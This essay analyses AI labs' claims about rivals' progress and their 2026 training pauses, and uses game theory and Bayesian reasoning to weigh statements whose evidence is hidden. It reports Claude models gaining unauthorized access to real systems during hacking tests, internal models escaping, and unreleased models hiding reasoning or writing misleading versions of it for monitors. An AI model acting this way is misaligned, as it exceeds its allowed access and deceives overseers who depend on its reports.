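Anthropic disclosed its own stronger model, which it called Model 2, in its Risk Report of August 14. The company had no plans to release Model 2, but its staff used it heavily for programming and generating training data. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release.

Anthropic compared Model 2 with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Thezvi lists the main results:

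- Model 2 was "somewhat more capable" than Mythos 5 and noticeably better for internal work, but the jump was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.
- On AECI, an index of overall ability, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead.
- On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%.

Thezvi equates 1.5 points with about a month of progress. At the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch found on its own index, 1.5 points would take 39 days, if the two scales are comparable. The gap on the research test looks much larger, with Model 2 scoring 12.5 points more than Mythos Preview's successor. But Mythos Preview itself had scored 54.8%, more than its successor, and Model 2 gained 8 points over that. Anthropic described another internal model as broadly similar to both Mythos Preview and its successor, so models of similar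 overall ability can apparently differ by four or five points on this test.

A rival that knew how good Mythos 5 was could infer that Anthropic had an unreleased model that was modestly better in general and probably much better at AI research, but not what Anthropic was training next. The Risk Report covered events only up to July 15, so its information about a model that was perhaps a month ahead was already a month old when rivals read it.

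Readers still drew opposite conclusions. Thezvi called Model 2 "the world's likely best model" and presumed it was several releases ahead for internal purposes. An analyst told Axios that Anthropic was essentially in the lead, and that continuing without a pause "would most likely propel them to reach AGI first". By contrast, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that the leap was smaller than Mythos Preview's and that Anthropic did not consider the resulting speedup of its research a risk.

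thezvi inferred that Model 2's improvement was big because Anthropic had compared it with a very large jump. This inference is weak, since "smaller than a very large jump" could also describe a tiny improvement. He makes a better point that Anthropic may not have trained Model 2 in all the skills the index covers, in which case the index would understate how useful the model is to Anthropic.

The disagreement is mostly about which measure to trust. General ability is a better guide to who is ahead now, but research ability may better predict who will lead in a year, because a model that speeds up research helps build its successors. Anthropic estimated that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress, but it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The public could not check whether Model 2 was the best model in the world,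 since Astra was also unreleased. Even with a clear lead, Anthropic would not have had to delay under its safety policy, whose requirement to delay applies only to much more capable models.

### The pause that reporters missed

OpenAI announced its pause four days after Anthropic published the Risk Report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, by contrast, considered a pause unnecessary as long as its safeguards held.

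But Anthropic had also paused some training. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, disclosed that the company had suspended its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, so the pause was probably under way while reporters were describing Anthropic as the lab that would not slow down.

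The two statements are compatible because Anthropic had suspended particular environments, not all work on its strongest models. But anyone who concluded in mid-August that OpenAI was slowing down while Anthropic raced ahead was partly wrong. If OpenAI's leaders also believed this, they had a mistaken reason to hurry. The pause could not reassure anyone because it was unannounced, as was Anthropic's decision to hold back a chatbot in 2022.

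Anthropic had also made slower, earlier changes that outsiders did not know about. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and similar work, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing most new features.

### What the labs said about slowing alone

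*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies endorsed the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* within hours of its publication on July 28. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). The statement asked the US government to help build the means for a slowdown. The labs' own statements that year differed in how much they promised to do without a slowdown.

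| Date in 2026 | Speaker | On slowing down | Belief about rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic | A unilateral slowdown could backfire | Less cautious developers would keep advancing |
| August 18 | OpenAI | It had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" | None given |
| August 31 | Anthropic | A company can put safety before speed, but pacing the whole field takes coordination | Without shared rules, labs may race to the bottom |
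| September 6 | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI | OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" | A lab must automate its research to stay at the frontier |
| September 11 | Sam Altman, to OpenAI staff | OpenAI is open to slowing alongside other labs | Others might agree to slow too |
| November 24 | Anthropic | It may hold back "even when it costs us" | Rivals may gain from the delay |
| November 30 | Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI | Superintelligence needs limits | Rivals gained when OpenAI paused |

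The June statement comes from a post that Dawn summarized, the same week Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report of Altman's remarks to staff.

Both companies have said that they will slow down alone when they judge it necessary, but that this isn't enough. Their position is a weaker claim than the popular summary that no lab can risk slowing down by itself, and it is easier to defend.

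Pachocki makes the fullest argument in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He expects current progress to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems increasingly develop their own successors. OpenAI's main safety check is to monitor the reasoning its models write out, and its tests show that this check is becoming less reliable. Pachocki therefore wants outside auditors or governments to enforce safety standards a lab must meet before it develops more capable models. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common in the meantime.

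Pachocki also gave two reasons why OpenAI keeps going. He called automated research "the only way to remain at the frontier", and he thought the best argument for training much smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI. Both reasons depend on what other developers will do, but he gave no evidence about any particular rival's progress or plans. He may have thought none was necessary, since several companies are obviously competing hard.

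Pachocki's most quoted sentence is a claim about competitors. He wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He could know this about OpenAI, but he had no comparable access to other labs. For Anthropic, at least, the claim has good public support, so outsiders don't need to see internal files. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote two days later that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

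In November, Pachocki proposed "common limits" on development that labs would promise not to cross until they could monitor AI much better (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

### When beliefs about rivals matter

Axios described the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by continuing no matter what the other does. If that is right, no information about a rival should change a lab's decision, and only enforcement would help.

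Lab leaders describe a different situation, in which they would rather slow down together than race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Suppose a lab values the outcomes as follows (the numbers are only an illustration):

| | Rival slows | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab slows** | 3 | 0 |
| **Lab continues** | 2 | 1 |

If the rival will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = *p* + 1. Slowing is therefore better for the lab if *p* is more than one half. The lab's choice depends on what it believes about the rival, so a false rumor that the rival is racing could keep both labs racing.

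Suppose getting ahead while the rival slows is worth 4 instead of 2. Continuing is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, which is always more than the 3*p* from slowing down. The lab will continue even if it is certain the rival has stopped, so a promise to slow down "if others do" is worth little unless somebody can enforce it.

Outsiders can't observe how much the labs value getting ahead. Nolan reported that both companies were preparing to sell shares at valuations of about a trillion dollars, which suggests they have a lot to gain from winning. But their leaders also say publicly that the technology could be catastrophic, and if they believe this, they would value a joint slowdown too. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, doubts the companies' sincerity because OpenAI worked to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would have required outside audits. OpenAI might prefer one national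 rule to many state ones, but lobbying against audits is still awkward for a company whose chief scientist wants auditors to enforce safety standards.

### Whether slowing down cost anything

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On November 30, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company had paused "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026).

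The Rupture Brief dates that pause to September. The pause OpenAI described in August followed the July breach, and the company restarted its large run before September began. Either OpenAI paused again after releasing Astra or someone got the month wrong. Outsiders can't measure how much a company lost by pausing without knowing when it paused.

In August, OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. But safer development would continue to require that computing power even if OpenAI never paused again.

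There was little outward sign that OpenAI lost ground. Its number of experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August, while its largest run was on hold, Fortune (2026) reports. That figure counts experiments of all sizes, and researchers may have run more small ones because they could not run the big one. Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI first warned about its hacking abilities. By September 11, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because demand was so high, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI also had a stronger internal model within days of Astra's release.

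Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos just before Astra came out. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the updates as a response to complaints about price, data sharing and unnecessary refusals. Anthropic may have won some customers with them during OpenAI's delay, but neither company has published figures that would show this.

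The episode is a poor test of the claim that slowing down means losing. The pause was too short to have a measurable effect. At 14 points a year, even a complete two-week stop would set OpenAI back only about half a point on Epoch's index, whose uncertainty range for a single model can be five points wide. OpenAI also paused only part of its work, and it did not really slow down alone, because Anthropic, its closest rival, was pausing part of its own training at about the same time.

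The overlap also doesn't show that one lab will follow another. An OpenAI researcher, posting under a pseudonym, wondered whether the pauses were a success for *Pacing the Frontier*, but both companies had just had alarming incidents of their own and could have paused because of those, without influencing each other.

The pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that any unilateral slowdown is ruinous, but they don't show whether a lab could stop for six months.

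### The November report on internal models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on November 24, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these had proved hard or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for human monitors. Some insiders thought training should stop altogether.

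There is good public evidence that the models are powerful. Anthropic's mathematician had used an unreleased Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of mathematical problems. The claim about control is harder to check. The July breach shows that internal models can escape, but the reports of hidden reasoning come from anonymous people, and Mills gives no test results to support them. More than two dozen sources are much stronger evidence than the rumor that led OpenAI to hurry in 2022. These sources were also describing models at companies they knew, not a competitor's plans.

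Neither company denied the report. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

A lab that stops releasing models can still use them to write code and run experiments, as Anthropic did with Model 2. Its rivals would see a slowdown in products, but the race to build better models could continue or even speed up. If competing labs kept their best models private, each would know less about the others' progress and could more easily believe that another was ahead.

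### Can a lab slow down alone?

The argument that a lab can't safely slow down alone is that others would continue, overtake it and be less careful. Anthropic made much the same argument when it rewrote its safety policy in February. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who said companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Officials and labs also worry that a slowdown would give China the lead.

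OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have the money and staff to continue if another lab stops. Whether rivals would overtake that lab depends on how long it stops and how far ahead it is. If Chinese developers are six months behind and keep their present pace, a two-week pause would use up about 8% of the lead and a six-week pause about 23%, so a lab could pause briefly and keep most of its lead over them. American rivals are much closer to each other, and OpenAI or Anthropic could lose first place to the other in weeks.

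Losing first place is a safety problem only if the new leader is less careful, and OpenAI and Anthropic can't each be the more careful of the two. In August, OpenAI publicly paused before Anthropic did. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, thought "neither company is acting responsibly". If Coxon is right, which company leads matters less than how fast both are moving. The argument for staying ahead is stronger when the rivals are developers with weaker safeguards than both companies, if any are close enough to take the lead.

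Slowing down can also help a company compete. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that the company would have lost more researchers if it had not paused. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) reports Altman's statement in September that a greater focus on safety would have drawbacks but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American AI companies.

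Critics of *Pacing the Frontier* complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself, according to The AI Daily Brief. That is fair about each lab's own training runs, but no lab can stop its competitors' runs. The lack of numbers is harder to excuse, because labs that say they can't slow down alone could estimate how long they could pause before a rival passed them, and which rival it would be. OpenAI is speeding up enough to have some room to slow down. On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, it also announced that its research organization was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

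Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the summer's pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of each lab deciding as it goes. Anthropic has since made its plans more predictable. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

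The six-week delay should be a better test than the August pauses, because Anthropic announced it in advance and OpenAI has no known comparable delay. But at Epoch's rate, the delay would set Anthropic back only about 1.6 points, roughly the gap between Mythos 5 and Model 2.

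## How to weigh a claim whose evidence is hidden

When a lab says that rivals would overtake it if it paused for long, outsiders can't see what it knows about those rivals. They can still ask how likely the lab would be to say this if it were false. If the lab would be equally likely to make the claim whether it was true or false, the statement shouldn't change their opinion, however well informed the lab may be.

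Bayes' rule turns that question into arithmetic. Its odds form is:

odds afterward = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves them unchanged. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) bases its definition of good news on the same ratio, and calls a signal neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth is. A lab's remark that rivals are "close behind" is nearly neutral, because labs can make it in almost any circumstances.

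### A worked example

Suppose a lab announces that a rival will match it within six months. All the numbers in this example are invented. Before the announcement, an outsider puts the chance at 40%, which is odds of 0.4/0.6, or 2/3. The lab gains if people believe the claim, perhaps because it wants to release a model early. It would make the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false, so:

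2/3 × 0.9/0.6 = 1

Odds of 1 mean a probability of 50%. The announcement is weak evidence because a lab with this much to gain would often have made it even if the claim were false.

A skeptic then asks the lab for something it could share with almost no effort or risk, such as the name of the test it used to compare the two models, and the lab declines. Labs are often secretive out of habit, so it might decline with probability 0.5 even if the claim were true. If the claim were false, it would decline with probability 0.9. The odds fall from 1 to 0.5/0.9, and the outsider's belief falls to about 36%, which is lower than before the lab said anything.

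| What the outsider observes | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab that gains from the claim makes it | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 40% to 50% |
| The lab then refuses a cheap check | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 50% to 36% |
| The lab instead agrees to the check | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 50% to 83% |
| A lab that would gain from the claim never makes it | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 40% to 14% |
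| A lab that loses from the claim makes it | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 40% to 87% |

If a lab's agreement to have its evidence checked would raise belief in its claim, a refusal must lower it. Suppose an outsider gives the claim a 50% chance of being true and expects a refusal 70% of the time. If a refusal would lower that belief to 36% and agreement would raise it to 83%, the weighted average is still 50% (0.7 × 36% + 0.3 × 83%). Someone who would be reassured by seeing the evidence but treats a refusal as neutral is making an arithmetic mistake. The rise to 83% reflects only the lab's willingness to be checked, and the result of the check could then move belief much further in either direction.

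The last row is a statement against interest. A lab about to sell shares would rather not tell investors that a rival is catching up, and would hardly ever say so if it were false. In a real example, Tang Jie said days after Zhipu's listing that China's gap with the United States might be widening.

A claimant's interests are often mixed, as Anthropic's were when it judged that GLM-5.3 had hacking abilities comparable to those of Mythos. A fair likelihood ratio for such a statement is between 1.5 and 10, depending on which motive was stronger.

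### Why cheap talk stays vague

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from such a statement when the speaker knows the truth but wants a slightly different outcome than the listener does.

In the simplest version applied to labs, *x* is how close a rival really is, from 0 (nowhere near) to 1 (level), with every value equally likely. The lab knows *x*, but the public doesn't. The public wants its level of alarm to equal *x*, while the lab wants it to equal *x* + *b*, where *b* is the lab's bias.

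Sobel and Crawford proved that the lab's statement can then reveal only which of several ranges *x* falls in. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the arithmetic for this case. A lab whose rival sits exactly on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between the two statements, because otherwise labs near the border would switch. That condition makes each range 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *N* ranges, the lengths add up to 1 only if the first range has the length

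(1 − 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*) / *N*

This is positive only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1, which limits how many ranges the lab can distinguish.

With a bias of 0.1, two ranges are allowed because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.4, but three are not because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.1 = 1.2. So the lab can only say "far" or "close". The first range is (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3 long, so "far" covers everything from 0 to 0.3 and "close" covers everything from 0.3 to 1. The public responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A lab at the border of 0.3 wants an alarm of 0.4, halfway between the two, so it has no reason to prefer either word.

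"Close" therefore covers 70% of the possibilities, including many in which the rival is not very close. More precise words would not help, because if the public believed a report of 0.5, a lab whose rival was at 0.4 would report 0.5 too.

A smaller bias allows more detail. The lab can distinguish seven ranges with a bias of 0.01 and four with a bias of 0.04. Once the bias reaches 1/4, it can't distinguish even two, because the first range shrinks to nothing. A lab whose rival is nowhere near then wants an alarm of 0.25, halfway between 0 and the 0.5 that "close" would produce, and every other lab strictly prefers "close". All labs therefore say "close", so the public learns nothing and responds with the average of 0.5.

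The public could correct for the bias by subtracting 0.1 from whatever the lab reports, but only until the lab notices and adds 0.2. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight language models the speaker's part. Without hints about the strategy, the models mostly announced the true value plus their bias rather than inflating further, so anyone who knew the bias could work out the truth. The researchers also cite laboratory studies in which people revealed more than the theory predicts. Chung and Harbaugh found that most of their experimental subjects had at least some aversion to lying. Lab executives probably do too, so a heavily biased lab's statement may be slightly informative, even though in the theoretical model it is worth nothing.

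The model also assumes that the public knows how biased the lab is. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a variant by Morgan and Stocken in which the listener is unsure of the speaker's bias. An unbiased speaker can then convey low values precisely but not high ones, because a biased speaker would exaggerate upward. If the same holds for labs, an honest lab can credibly report, in some detail, that a rival is far behind. When it warns that a rival is close, it needs evidence for people to distinguish it from a lab that exaggerates.

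Private statements can be more informative than public ones because the speaker and listener may have more similar goals. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under certain assumptions, a listener gains more when the two sides' preferences are more alike. OpenAI's founders wanted much the same thing when they emailed each other about Google in 2015, so those emails are good evidence of what they believed. Musk's pessimism in January 2018 deserves less weight because he and OpenAI's other leaders wanted different things by then.

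### When silence counts against the speaker

A lab that has a test result or a dated document can show it to somebody, and outsiders can learn from whether it does. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into cheap talk and models in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie.

The second approach began with Milgrom and with Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). In Milgrom's model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman conceals is as bad as it could be. The salesman's best strategy is then to reveal everything relevant.

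Suppose the strength of a lab's evidence is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and the lab loses nothing by showing it. If every lab kept quiet, outsiders would assume the average, 3, so labs with a 4 or a 5 would do better by showing their evidence. Once they do, the silent labs are those with a 1, 2 or 3. Their average is 2, so labs with a 3 show their evidence too. That leaves labs with a 1 or 2, and those with a 2 now do better by showing theirs. Only labs with a 1 have no reason to show their evidence, so outsiders are right to assume that a silent lab has a 1.

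People in experiments don't reason this far. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had pairs of subjects play almost exactly this game for 45 rounds. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or skip. The guesser then guessed the number, and the sender earned more when the guess was higher. Many guessers chose numbers far above the average hidden number, and senders exploited this by hiding more numbers than the theory predicts. The guessers saw no results between rounds, and they did not learn to be more suspicious.

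Jin and colleagues tried several remedies. Telling guessers the average number that senders had disclosed made no difference, but telling them how often senders had disclosed each number improved their guesses and led senders to disclose more. The public gets no such statistics about labs. It hears about the evidence that labs publish but seldom hears how often labs with weak evidence say nothing, so it too probably assumes that undisclosed evidence is stronger than it is.

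### When silence is innocent

Extreme skepticism makes sense only if the speaker certainly has evidence and can easily show it. In *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides, Jiang (2025) works through what happens when either condition fails.

In the first case, a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia, disclosure has a cost. Suppose the strength of a lab's evidence is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and disclosure has a cost of *k* on the same scale. A lab shows its evidence only if the strength minus *k* is greater than the strength outsiders assume when a lab is silent, which makes the cutoff 2*k*. With a cost of 0.2, labs hide everything below 0.4, and outsiders should treat silence as a strength of 0.2. With a cost of 0.5 or more, no lab discloses anything, and outsiders can infer from silence only that the cost of disclosure is high.

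Jiang notes that this model has motivated research on whether companies disclose less when they face more competition. Frontier labs face a lot of competition, and showing what they know about a rival may expose a source or reveal how they detect copying. In the worked example, a lab is asked for evidence that would identify an informant. It might refuse with probability 0.95 if its claim were true and 0.98 if it were false, so a refusal would lower belief in the claim only from 50% to 49%.

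Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information whose release would not affect their company's earnings. One answer is that outsiders can't tell whether the manager has any. Let *p* be the probability that a lab holds no evidence. If the strength of evidence is again equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, Jiang's equations give the strength that outsiders should assume when a lab says nothing:

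√*p* / (1 + √*p*)

If the chance that the lab has no evidence is 25%, this is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. If the chance is only 1%, it is about 0.09, which is close to assuming the worst. At 100%, it is 0.5, the plain average, because silence then carries no information.

Lack of evidence is an innocent reason for a lab to say nothing about a rival's progress. But if the lab told the public that a rival would catch up in six months and had no evidence for it, it should not have sounded so sure.

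These conditions separate the cases fairly well. Anthropic hasn't published its logs of suspected copying, but that means little because the logs would expose customers. It also hasn't published figures from its own research on distillation. That counts against the claim that copying explains much of Chinese labs' progress, though perhaps only slightly, since the figures might have taught copiers something about what works.

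### How sure is sure enough

A probability does not by itself settle what a lab should do. Suppose that racing gains *g*, compared with waiting, if the rival really is close, and loses *c* if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that the rival is close, racing is worthwhile when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means when

*p* > *c* / (*g* + *c*)

If needless racing does three times as much harm as justified racing does good, the threshold is 75%. In the worked example, the lab's announcement (50%) would not justify racing, but the statement against interest (87%) would. If the lab had agreed to the check, its willingness alone (83%) would have been enough to justify racing.

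Two people can agree on how likely a claim is to be true and still disagree about the decision. A lab that gets the profits from being first but bears only part of the harm from an accident may face a loss one third the size of its gain, so it would race at any probability above 25%. At 50% it would race, while the public, whose threshold is 75%, would want it to wait. This can happen even if the lab hasn't exaggerated anything. The lab would also race at 36% and at 83%, so it has no selfish reason to find out more about its rival before deciding.

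The strength of evidence a lab needs also depends on the action. When OpenAI declared a code red in December 2025, a false alarm would mostly have delayed advertising and other plans, so even modest evidence about Gemini 3 could justify it. Removing a safeguard against biological weapons requires much stronger evidence. If removing it on a false claim would do 99 times as much harm as removing it on a true one would do good, the lab should be at least 99% sure the claim is true.

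Musk's advice that it was better to overestimate competitors does not separate what to believe from what to do. If he thought complacency was the worse mistake, he could have lowered his threshold for acting without inflating his estimate. A deliberately inflated estimate causes trouble later, because colleagues may reuse it for decisions where haste is the worse mistake.

The wording of a safety framework can also imply a threshold. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards before it lowers its own. If that means being 95% sure, OpenAI is treating the harm of a mistaken reduction as 19 times the benefit of a justified one. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, being in the lead obliges the company to delay a highly capable model only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. If clear evidence means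 90% confidence, Anthropic is free to continue whenever it sees more than a 10% chance of a close rival. That would be the right rule only if the harm of rushing needlessly were one ninth of the benefit of rushing when a rival is close. Few people who worry about catastrophic risk would deliberately choose that ratio, though Anthropic may not see its policy this way and can always pause when the policy doesn't require it to.

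### Track records

A lab's past claims help outsiders estimate how often it would make a false one, but the share that came true is easy to misread without knowing how often rivals catch up anyway. If the worked example happened 100 times, the rival would catch up in 40 cases, and the lab would have predicted it in 36 of them. The lab would also have predicted it in 36 of the 60 cases where the rival failed to catch up. Half of the lab's 72 predictions would come true, which makes them slightly informative, because somebody who ignored the lab would expect the rival to catch up only 40% of the time. A lab whose warnings come true 90% of the time deserves no credit if rivals would catch up in 90% of such cases anyway.

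The known record is far too short to calculate error rates, and it includes errors in both directions. Musk overrated Google's lead, more or less deliberately. Anthropic underrated OpenAI when Logan Graham forecast that rivals would need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview, because OpenAI took less time. A reader who assumed that labs exaggerate how close their rivals are would have lengthened Graham's estimate and made it less accurate.

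Skill at judging one kind of claim may not carry over to another. A lab that is good at forecasting a rival's test scores can still be bad at judging the rival's intentions, because it sees test results several times a year but almost never finds out whether it was right about intentions.

Reputation can also make labs more honest. Blume and colleagues describe a model by Olszewski in which a speaker who cares enough about appearing honest reveals everything. The listener has some information of its own, which helps it catch a lie. A lab that says only that rivals are "blazing ahead" has little reputation at stake, because no later event could show that the claim was wrong.

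### Agreement among people who want different things

When three labs make the same claim and all gain from it, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If belief in the claim starts at 40% and each lab's statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, three statements reached independently would have a combined ratio of about 3.4 and raise belief to 69%. But if all three labs are repeating one rumor, belief rises only to 50%, because the second and third statements add no evidence. The US agencies' advisory on distillation raises this problem, since the agencies may have relied on OpenAI's and Anthropic's own findings.

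Agreement is stronger evidence when one of the parties would have preferred to deny the claim. Confirmation from a lab that gains from the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and confirmation from a lab that loses from it has a ratio of 10. If the two labs got their information from different sources, the combined ratio is 15, which raises belief in the claim from 40% to 91%.

Agreement between two parties is stronger evidence for a claim when they have opposed interests in the claim itself. Dario Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang wanted opposite policies on selling chips to China, but a small gap between the US and China helped both their arguments, so their agreement about it adds little. The lag that Epoch AI, METR and CAISI measured is better evidence, mainly because others can repeat the tests they ran or compiled.

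### When the lab believes it

A lab that makes a false claim may be lying or mistaken, and so far the difference has not mattered. In the worked example, the 0.6 could apply to a lab that bluffs or to one that sincerely overrates its rivals, and belief would rise to 50% either way. The difference matters when outsiders look for better evidence, because some kinds of evidence rule out lies but not mistakes.

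A statement against interest is better evidence that a speaker is sincere than that he is right. Tang had no reason to invent a widening gap, but he could have misjudged it. Suppose honest mistakes lead a lab with nothing to gain to make the claim 20% of the time when it is false, rather than 5%. The likelihood ratio drops from 10 to 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and belief rises only to about 63%, which is below the 75% threshold. A lab's willingness to open its files is also better evidence of sincerity than of accuracy. OpenAI's leaders in 2022 could have truthfully told an auditor that they had heard Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot, whether or not that was true.

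Labs may overrate rivals even if every employee is honest and competent. The analysis of auctions in Milgrom's paper helps explain why, through what economists call the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the oil under a piece of land, the company with the highest estimate of its value tends to win, so the winner has usually overestimated, even if the estimates are right on average.

Something similar can happen to warnings inside a lab. Suppose ten employees each estimate when a rival will catch up, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of two months. The average of the ten will be about right. But if only the most alarming estimate reaches the chief executive, it will be about three months too early on average. The stories about DeepMind that Shivon Zilis passed on to Musk may have gone through a similar filter, since people rarely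 forward reports that a competitor has done nothing unusual.

Milgrom notes that bidders can protect themselves by bidding less and gathering more information. A lab could likewise ask how many people looked at a rival and saw nothing alarming. Outsiders should ask the lab the same question, which it could answer without naming anyone.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

Nobody knows the probability that a lab would make a false claim, so a critic could fairly say that putting it at 0.6 makes a guess look like a measurement. Anyone who wants a particular answer can also pick the inputs that produce it.

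One reply is to change the inputs and see which conclusions survive:

| Starting belief | After a self-interested claim | After the claim and a refused check | After a statement against interest | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 17% | 71% | 12 |
| 40% | 50% | 36% | 87% | 4.5 |
| 60% | 69% | 56% | 94% | 2 |

The self-interested claim stays below the 75% threshold from all three starting points, and the refusal always lowers belief. The statement against interest passes the threshold from two starting points and just misses it from the third. These results are more reliable than any single number in the table.

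The last column also makes the disagreement easier to discuss. Suppose the starting probability is 40% and the lab would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true. The claim is then enough to justify racing only if the lab would make it less than 20% of the time if it were false. People can argue about whether a particular lab is that scrupulous without agreeing on an exact figure.

Some estimates can draw on past data. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese developers matched only one of OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 within six months. That makes 40% a reasonable starting probability for a similar claim about them, though it rests on only three overlapping cases. Claims about a rival's intentions usually have no such record, so the starting estimate should be a wide range. If the decision would change between the two ends of that range, the claim has not justified it.

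People who avoid numbers are still guessing. Someone who accepts a lab's warning because "they must know something" is assuming that the lab would seldom give the warning without knowing something, which is a guess about the same probability that was put at 0.6. Writing the figure down before the lab speaks at least makes it harder to adjust afterward.

### The six cases compared

| Case | What did the lab claim? | Which decision did it support? | What did the lab disclose? | What came to light later? | Would the decision have differed had the claim been false? |
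|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on Google and Anthropic, 2015–2022 | Google would win the race to AGI; Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot | Founding OpenAI and raising more money; hurrying ChatGPT | Almost nothing at the time | Google led, but not permanently; Anthropic had a chatbot but apparently no launch planned | Perhaps, for the founding; for ChatGPT, probably only the timing |
| The Chinese lag since 2025 | Chinese developers are close behind | Calls for chip controls and lighter regulation; earlier releases | Few figures from the labs, but outsiders could test the Chinese models | Tests found lags of around six to eight months | Mostly not; Amodei wanted chip controls before R1 |
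| Distillation, 2025–2026 | Chinese labs copied American models, which explains much of their progress | Stricter account checks; requests for government action | Counts and methods, but no logs | Larger counts, but no figures for how much copying helped | Account checks, no; sanctions on named companies, yes |
| Anthropic's safety policy, 2026 | Less careful rivals would set the pace if it paused alone | Dropping its commitment to pause alone | A general argument that named no rival | Nothing that tests it | Partly; Anthropic had other reasons too |
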